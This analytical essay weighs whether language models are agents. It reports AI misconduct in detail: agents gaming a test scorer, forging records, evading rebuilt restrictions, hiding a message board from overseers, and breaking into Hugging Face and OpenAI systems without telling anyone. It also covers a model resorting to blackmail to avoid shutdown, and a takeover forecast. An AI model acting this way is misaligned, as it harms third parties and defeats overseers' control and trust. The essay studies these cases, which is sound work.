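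The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers divided the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but their errors were more incoherent, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

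Larger models weren't reliably more coherent in their errors. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors stayed as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, the ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than the ability to move toward it consistently. The researchers expect that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

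This is some of the best evidence for the framing's doubts about rogue agents, but error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the total error falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half from bias and half from variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, with 0.02 from bias and 0.08 from variance. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error and would be much better at carrying out a plan.

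Correcting errors can also reduce variance. Suppose each action adds an independent error with variance σ². Without correction, the total variance after 100 actions is 100σ². If the system removes half of its accumulated error before each new action, the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3σ². Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduced variance about as much as theory predicts. They point out that averaging is often impossible in the real world, where nobody can undo the first action and try again. But a model that reads its error messages can sometimes correct a mistake without undoing the earlier action.

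The researchers also believe that the reward in the experiment's tasks matched what people wanted. They warn that a badly chosen reward could create a bias that comes to dominate as models improve. The program that prints the expected outputs is this kind of failure, because it would be wrong in the same way every time and a more capable model would make it work more reliably.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi deny that language models are optimisers, but they leave out a qualification. Hägele and colleagues make that claim about models "prior to reinforcement learning", and add that models "have to be trained to act as an optimizer". They think such training is hard, and their results support them. But they didn't compare the same models before and after reinforcement learning, so their experiment can't show whether it makes models more or less coherent.

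### The framing's criteria for an agent

The framing's first criterion is perceiving and acting on a changing world. Training on maths answers does little to meet it, because a maths problem stays the same while the model works on it. Training with a search engine or a command line does more, because each query or command affects what the model reads next, and the reward depends on how the model responds. A model trained this way meets the criterion, although its world may consist only of files and web pages.

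A text model trained with reinforcement learning only partly meets the second criterion, revising its models of the world. During training, results change the model's parameters, which may include whatever it has learned about how things work. But an algorithm makes these changes, not the model itself, and they usually stop when the company releases the model. Farrell and Shalizi point out that companies update the largest models only at long intervals because training them is so expensive. Between updates, a model can use what it reads during a task, but unlike a two-year-old, who can learn while acting on the world, it won't remember any of it later unless some program saves it.

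Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to form new goals. Developers choose the reward, and a model that cheats on a programming test is still earning the reward they chose. This reward hacking shows that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't want, which is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model has formed a goal of its own.

Shalizi's stronger claim, that models don't even have the kind of goal a thermostat has, is harder to defend for models trained with reinforcement learning. Yang found that the length of a model's reasoning moved towards whatever length earned the most reward under its token limit. Models that had tended to hit a tight limit before finishing learned to finish within it, while models with a generous limit learned to write more. The reward explains this difference, which human text can't account for.

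Even so, writing at a length that suits the reward might be only a habit, and no more evidence of a goal than a fox's thick fur is. To find out whether a trained model pursues results or only has habits that used to produce them, researchers would have to block its usual way of getting a reward and see whether it found another.

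## What models deployed as agents have done, and how to read it

OpenAI accidentally ran something like this test in July 2026. Its agents had been misusing an internal service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, which erased the messages and closed some of the routes the agents had used. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Within a week, about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

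This is some evidence that the agents were pursuing a result and not just repeating a habit. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had trained the agents' model during the weeks when the earlier messages existed. In July the agents used a new method for an existing idea, leaving messages.

### The agent loop

The agents ran in the same kind of loop as the one that kept a website running. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that this prompt would soon grow too long, so the program summarises the older parts. An agent that runs for days is therefore working partly from summaries of its earlier commands and their results.

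An episode from OpenAI's training in May shows how such a loop can stray from its task. An agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It wrote that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, and with its next command it left a note on the shared service asking for an upload. The note was the first post on what became a message board.

If that loop had a goal, the goal could be in several places. People chose the task, the prompt described it, the program repeatedly called the model for another action, and the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) determined which action came next. Changing one of these while keeping the others fixed would show how much it contributes.

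OpenAI did a version of this after the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into other systems during the same hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the program and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. So the program and instructions matter a great deal. But the weights could still be part of the cause, just as a driver who speeds only on roads without cameras still has a tendency to speed.

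There is also evidence that the weights contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that it had more control over the computer than anyone had intended, used it to change the time, and earned its reward.

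The person who wrote that task wanted a post with the right time on it, and the agent delivered one. But it did so in a way the person didn't want, and the reward made it more likely to do the same next time. The danger therefore lies in both the instructions and the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in July were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking, so it had switched off the safeguards that stop its products from doing it. It hadn't given the agents direct access to the internet, and it meant them to work separately. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag.

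*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

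On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained it. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to expect such a check. Until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into finding ways to deceive the scorer.

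Some agents acted somewhat like managers. One had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others recruited agents for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. These recruits were nearly out of budget. One tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others, and the recruit seems to have gone ahead.

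On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws to get into the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in. They ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

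Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents also attacked OpenAI's systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day finally led the company to discover what was happening. Before then, a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and on 27 June staff had traced strange network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

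### What the agents wrote about it

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes solutions more, and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding answers online. But most of these agents already had the right flag, and an agent that only wanted the answers would presumably have stopped once it had them.

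Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, but nearly all of them carried on. Among the exceptions, one called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third, while taking part in the break-in, proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent, also taking part, vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped the idea.

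No agent told a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what the agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small trials. When the agents reasoned about these methods, they wrote about fooling the scorer and only rarely about hiding anything from people.

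The investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which the company had asked them to add. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

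A bigger problem is that people read only a small part of the evidence. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise them. It made mistakes, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

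These doubts are more about the motives than the events. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI told it where the attack had come from.

### Four readings of the attack

Cotra, writing for herself rather than for METR, sees the attack as a warning of an AI takeover, and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, the cheating people knew about was on the scale of a single agent editing a test so that its program passed. Compared with that, she thinks, the July agents had gone more than halfway to a takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could recruit later, better models and gradually gain control as the company handed more of its work to those models.

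If Cotra is right, we should expect agents to start trying as hard to hide from people as these ones tried to hide from a scorer. There is little evidence for this from July. The agents also got in one another's way, and their main project was based on a mistake. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of them waited for it to come back. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been.

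That may be true, but "more than half of the way" implies that we know how hard the rest would be, and nobody does. Going from one cheating agent to 1,200 may be much easier than going from pursuing a test score to pursuing control of a company.

Eryk Salvaggio doesn't think the agents went rogue. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he points out that OpenAI removed the safeguards, gave the agents tasks with no answer and no way to quit, and left a path open to the internet. He calls the agents a "stochastic flock" because they were mostly one model run many times, and running a model 1,000 times can repeat one mistake 1,000 times.

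If this reading is right, the trouble should be concentrated in the tasks without answers and should largely disappear when people restore the safeguards. OpenAI's figures fit both predictions. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. The hundredfold reduction with the safeguards back in place fits the second prediction. Most agents never used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 6% did.

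The protein file is harder for Salvaggio to explain. Nobody meant to give that agent an impossible task, but the task depended on a file it couldn't reach, and people send each other dead links every day. If an unreachable file is enough to start agents looking for a way round their restrictions, the conditions for trouble are common. One mistake made 1,000 times is also a poor description of agents that divided up the work, argued about tactics and occasionally refused. Salvaggio is right that the word "rogue" can distract from OpenAI's decisions, but agents can be dangerous even when people are to blame for the accident.

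Newport also blames the company, and wants strict liability for any damage such loops cause. He says a program that carries out thousands of model answers in a row will almost certainly garble the original goal, as in a game of telephone. He warns against taking the agents' written reasoning at face value, since studies have found that models sometimes produce plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer.

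The July agents drifted far from their tasks, but unlike a message in a game of telephone, which drifts in no particular direction, they kept trying to pass the test for days, and when one approach failed they tried another. Newport also corrected part of his account. He had explained the swarm as an ordinary technique in which one loop hands parts of its job to others, but on 1 September he added that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops.

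His warning about written reasoning is sounder, though it applies better to agents' explanations of their actions than to messages other agents can use. An agent's explanation of why it broke into a server may well be false, but a message containing a working password lets other agents in whether or not the agent that posted it could explain why it did so.

Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with the help of AI, argues that text can guide an agent's actions without being true. He calls such text an "operative fiction". His best example is the scorer's imaginary check. He also cites an agent that held back because attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although nothing had changed except what it had read.

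Rao's reading implies that changing what agents read or write should change what they do, even if everything else stays the same. He suggests telling agents different things about a scorer while leaving the scorer unchanged. He also suggests fixing the security failures and then giving a large group of agents a safe message board. If they organised themselves again, bad security would explain the escape but not the swarm.

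The agents had an ordinary false belief about the scorer. They got it from the paper that describes the test, and a careful person might have formed it too, so "fiction" isn't quite the right word. Such a belief also leads to a break-in only if something is already pushing the agent towards a passing score. Rao's account doesn't explain that push, but OpenAI's evidence suggests that much of it came from training.

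Rao separates some claims that others treat as one. He thinks the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own, and this seems right. Salvaggio best explains why the attack started, and Rao best explains why it took such a strange form. Cotra's reading is mainly a forecast, so the most important test of it will be whether agents start hiding from people.

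### Culture on the message board

Gopnik has said she would reconsider her view for a system that explored the world on its own and changed its mind because of what it found. Some of the July agents came fairly close. Their computers kept resetting, and several agents tried to find out why. An early hypothesis was that memory errors caused the resets, but it lost support because other agents reported resets when memory wasn't under strain. One agent then built an automatic logging system to collect better data.

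The models did this for a test score, whereas a two-year-old would do it without one. Some also reported patterns on very little evidence. Still, they explored and then revised their conclusions during the task, without any retraining.

The framing is more helpful with the board itself. When the board became crowded, one agent created a personal inbox and told others how to use it. Some hours later, another agent inspected a similar inbox and copied the idea. Inboxes spread, and so did the false belief about the scorer. Yiu and colleagues would call this transmission, which passes on an idea whether or not it is true. The agents had built their own cultural technology, which made them more dangerous.

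### Acting out stories about AI

The explanation closest to the cultural-technology framing is that models misbehave because they were trained on so many stories in which AI misbehaves. In a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online. Silicon Canals reports a blackmail rate of 96% in one simulated company, and stresses that the figure comes from a constructed test, not ordinary use. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the model most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction.

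The Next Web (2026) argues reassuringly that the test resembled the opening of a familiar story about a cornered machine, so the model continued the story. On this reading, the behavior isn't mysterious, as it would be if the model really had goals.

The stories can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic says its later models never blackmail anyone, and those models were presumably trained on much the same stories. Euronews (2026) reports that the company had also trained them on examples of ethical reasoning and favourable portrayals of AI. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic's researchers considered several hypotheses and favoured the one that gaps in safety training let behaviour from pretraining come back when the model acted as an agent.

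*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stories directly by training small models from scratch. The researchers made four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which differed only in what their training text said about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

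The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions describing a situation and offering one good action and one bad one. In a question based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Before any later training, the models chose the bad action this often:

| What the model had read | Questions matched by invented documents | Other questions |
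|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and unlike the effect of the extra bad examples, it carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Random guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect guessing, though guessing can't explain the drop to 9%.

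All four models then received the same further training, which included examples of safe behaviour. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model first trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one first trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

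This is good evidence that what models read about AI affects which actions they choose in written scenarios. The models had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have used them. The results also suggest that people who write about dangerous AI may be adding slightly to the danger. They don't need to stop, since adding good examples worked much better than removing everything else.

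Stories about AI explain the July attack less well than they explain the blackmail. The machine in science fiction usually tries to survive and escape from people, whereas the July agents wrote mostly about a scorer, and some agreed to experiments that could end their own runs. They might have been playing another part, since human writing is also full of hackers and loyal comrades. But a model's pretraining text doesn't change during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that forbidden probing became more common as that training went on. Rewards must therefore have contributed, perhaps by making an existing role more likely. OpenAI is still adding more material on safe behaviour to its pretraining text, so it seems to think that text matters too.

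### Whether imitation is less dangerous

If a model breaks into a server, the server is just as compromised even if the model was only playing a role. Whether the model was imitating a story matters more for how to stop it. A model that is continuing a story should behave differently once its prompt no longer resembles that story, so the people who write its instructions may be able to correct it easily. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured is encouraging in this respect.

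The same sensitivity makes it easy to trigger harmful behavior in an imitator. On the role-play account, a conversation gradually narrows down which character a model is playing, and when the model is an agent, the results of its actions narrow this further. An agent that comes across stolen passwords and a crowd of excited hackers has a prompt that looks more and more like a story about hackers, which may be one reason so many agents joined the attack so quickly. Role play would be reassuring if the developer controlled everything the model read, but an agent with internet access also reads text from strangers and other agents, some of which may be written to make it play a criminal.

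In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) doubt that much of the research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want, is good enough to settle such questions. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, and want it to avoid the same mistakes. The ape researchers were too quick to see human abilities in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and had no strong theory to test. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but he studied recordings of Nim and concluded that much of the chimp's signing imitated or responded to his teachers.

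The blackmail test is open to this criticism because its designers put the model in a situation that invited blackmail. Tice's experiment does better, since it compares models that differ only in the text they were trained on. The July attack also avoids the problem, because nobody designed it to make the agents look sinister, and a break-in needs much less interpretation than a chimpanzee's gestures. One confirmed case shows that agents can do this, but not how often they would or why.

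The criticism applies better to the language people use about the attack. Wijk and colleagues write of "peer altruism", but they may have seen no more than an agent using the rest of its budget on something that could help only other agents. A commenter on Newport's essay defended talk of goals and beliefs by arguing that it lets people make testable predictions. For example, the agents might not have done much of what they did without their false belief that the scorer would check their methods. OpenAI could test this by telling a new group of agents, in a properly sealed environment, exactly how the scorer works. The false belief would explain much of the attack if those agents submitted their flags and stopped, but not if they still tried to break out.

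## Whether models can discover what nobody has written down

The July agents got into Hugging Face by using previously unknown flaws in its software. Under the cultural-technology framing, models should be bad at finding such flaws. Farrell gives the reason in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, which argues that language models have no direct contact with the world and that this sharply limits how usefully they can innovate. According to the John Templeton Foundation's account of her talk in Los Angeles, Gopnik said that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it.

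If models can only rearrange what people already know, some fears about AI look much less urgent. Such models couldn't invent a new kind of weapon or work out how to build a better model than their developers can.

Yiu and colleagues state the claim most carefully. They distinguish interpolation, which stays within what people already know, from extrapolation, which goes beyond it. They think models are excellent at interpolation, such as inferring that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf from knowing that a two-foot ladder reaches a lower one, even without having seen anyone try. They argue that striking innovations need extrapolation, which means coping with something outside the training distribution, the range of text and situations that the training data make likely.

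They accept that models often produce text that is new in the way a Wikipedia entry is, which none of its editors could have produced alone. But they claim that models pass on and recombine what people have found, and that finding more requires contact with the world.

### Teapots and blickets

In one of their tests, people and models had to choose an object to do a job without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which goes with compasses but won't help; a round-bottomed teapot, which can be traced; and a stove. Choosing the teapot counted as innovation. In a separate task, meant to measure imitation, they had to choose the object that goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

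Forty-two children aged three to seven and 30 adults took part. The researchers asked each model every question six times, once for each order of the options.

| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Every model did worse at innovation than at imitation. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because the association between rulers and compasses in its training text led it to choose the ruler.

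Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) objected to the conclusion in *Reasoning about Affordances*. GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind the children, but the children were 10.5 points behind the adults, and nobody infers that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new questions, each with two misleading options instead of one. A hundred adults got about 86% right. GPT-4o was 12 to 14 points behind them when it had to answer immediately, but it scored 85% when the prompt told it to consider each object separately before choosing.

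Newer models still struggle when the question is more exact. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to name both an object and the part of it that would do the job, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. GPT-5.2 chose the right object 52% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 18%. Models did worse on rarer uses, as the cultural technology framing would predict.

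However, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate the tasks and their answers. When GPT-5.2 took the test, most of its answers differed from the ones it had generated, so some tasks may have more than one good solution. Inventing a puzzle from its answer may also be easier than solving it.

Yiu and colleagues' other test used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Since the researchers had made up the machine and the word, nobody could rely on what other people had said about blickets. Four-year-olds worked out the machine by playing with it. ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, received the children's results in words but failed to work out the rule.

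This comparison was uneven because the children chose their own tests, while the models read about someone else's. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. In the harder version of its task, the machine needed two particular objects at once. People who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 12% for people who proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's.

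Samiei and colleagues then let models run their own tests. There were four objects, any of which might matter, and two possible rules, which makes 2⁴ × 2 = 32 hypotheses. Each test only showed whether the machine switched on, so nobody could guarantee finding the right hypothesis in fewer than five tests. In the harder version, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of 51 (67%) for the adults. Most of the other models did much worse than the adults, and DeepSeek's chat model succeeded only once. The best human participants were more efficient than GPT-5, using about 8.5 tests to its 10.4.

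Gopnik co-wrote this paper, and its result for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with "terrible". But the paper compares GPT-5 with adults, and in earlier studies young children did better than adults on this kind of rule. GPT-5 may also have recognised the puzzle despite its new name ("nexiom" instead of "blicket"), since Yiu and colleagues had found earlier models citing their published papers on blickets.

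*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes another finding that fits the view of models as cultural technologies. In a 2025 study, models favoured causal rules in which any one object is enough to produce the effect, as adults do and young children don't. Adults write most of the text that models learn from, so the models may have inherited this bias.

The oldest results were fair evidence about the models of 2023, but they no longer show what models can do. The newer results suggest that some models can investigate a small, unfamiliar system if they can act on it, which agentic deployment allows.

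### Three kinds of novelty

People who argue about whether models can go "beyond the training distribution" may mean different things by it. One is a new combination of known ideas, such as tracing a teapot to draw a circle. Another is a new result that somebody can check, such as a proof of an open conjecture. A third is a new fact about the physical world, such as what an unfamiliar enzyme does.

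A new combination of known ideas may be worthless, but a proof made entirely of familiar steps can settle a question that has been open for 60 years. However, if nothing already written implies whether a powder melts at 80°C or 90°C, a chemist can't work out the answer by thinking, and somebody has to heat the powder.

The argument that models lack contact with the world is therefore strongest for physical facts and weakest for mathematics, which doesn't require a laboratory. A mathematician does still need some way to tell a correct proof from a wrong one.

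### Proposing and checking

Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of proving a conjecture each time it tries, and a program can reliably tell whether a proof is correct. The probability that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. Anyone who read a few of the attempts would think the model was hopeless at the problem, and anyone who saw only the proofs that passed would think it was brilliant.

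The checker must rarely accept a bad proof, because only about five of the 5,000 attempts will be correct. If it accepts one bad proof in 100, it will pass about 50 bad proofs along with the five good ones, and ten out of every eleven proofs it accepts will be wrong.

The model matters as much as the checker. Even a perfect checker would effectively never find a proof among tokens picked at random. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, a given 1,000-token proof would turn up about once in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ attempts. Learning from human mathematics raises the chance to one in 1,000.

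The attempts also have to be independent, but 5,000 runs of one model might all miss the same idea. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can reach the idea at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. Then the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is only about 20%, and another 5,000 attempts add almost nothing to it.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step, gives mathematicians a nearly perfect checker. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a Lean proof either compiles or doesn't, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

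### Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. This was useful, and it is the kind of help a very good library catalogue would give.

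Quanta Magazine describes a 2026 AI result that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. The branch was already known, so the result was a new combination, but the experts had missed it and then found it useful.

In August, Bloom chose 68 open problems for the research organisation Epoch AI. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of five models, which had one attempt at each problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of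 $218, and proved another for $247.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five solved problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

The repeated attempts show that real problems are not like 5,000 equal chances. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts at the rest. So success depended much more on the problem than on luck. But Epoch tried most of the unsolved problems only two to five times each, far too few to distinguish one chance in 1,000 from no chance. At $300 an attempt, 5,000 attempts at a single problem could cost $1.5 million.

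This is good evidence that a model can produce a new, checkable result. Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems by August 2026, and the models worked without internet access. The score may understate what Astra can do, because Astra had to write its proofs in Lean. When another OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

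By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a much larger collection that OpenAI had published that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but hasn't endorsed the findings.

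The first errors soon emerged. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half the results without full verification.

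Verification was still far from complete in late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others estimate how often it succeeds.

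The collection contains both checked discoveries and unchecked claims. The formal proofs deserve much more confidence than the rest, as long as their statements match the original problems. People have to check the other results themselves, and reading hundreds of papers will take them a long time.

Some of the papers are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, had he received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight into the bin. If that paper is correct, the model discovered something but failed to pass it on, which is the reverse of what the cultural-technology framing would lead us to expect.

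### The enzyme

New facts about the physical world are harder for a model to establish, and the best-known claim that one has done so is disputed. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports the objection of a Copenhagen group, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

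If the group is right, Gopnik's story of the stone soup fits this case well, because the group, like the villagers, had already brought the most important ingredient. Claude could still have contributed something, since people can have the right data for years without seeing what it means. Settling this would require comparing what the group told Claude with what Claude later produced.

Mathematics has had a similar dispute. Infobae reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI denies this. A proof checked in Lean can establish that the result is correct, but it can't establish who came up with the ideas.

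### Who made the discovery

Even in Epoch's test, where nobody had a solution, the model had a lot of help. Erdős and others had studied the problems, Bloom had chosen them, and people had built Lean and its library of known mathematics. The model could also use algebra software and search 476,000 mathematics papers.

A defender of the framing can say that all of this is human culture. Farrell and colleagues point out that science itself depended on cultural technologies such as coffee houses, fast mail, journals and peer review. They also expected large models to contribute to science, and they wrote in *Science* that models might reveal "unprecedented connections", including patterns no individual person could see. A model that proves a theorem by connecting two distant fields has done something they predicted.

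This is a good defence of the classification, but it gives less support to the claim by Yiu and colleagues that language models "are not innovators themselves". A human mathematician who settled one of these problems would also have used other people's papers, software and questions, and would still get credit for the result. Relying on culture therefore can't by itself disqualify a model as an innovator.

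It seems fairest to credit the model with the proof, people with the question, and the whole system with establishing that the proof is right. But people's share may be shrinking. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in OpenAI's collection were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model was, to a small extent, forming new goals, which only agents can do under the framing.

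How much credit a model deserves for a discovery hardly matters for catastrophic risk. A weapon that a model, a checker and a criminal discover together is just as deadly as one the model discovers alone.

### Discovery and catastrophe

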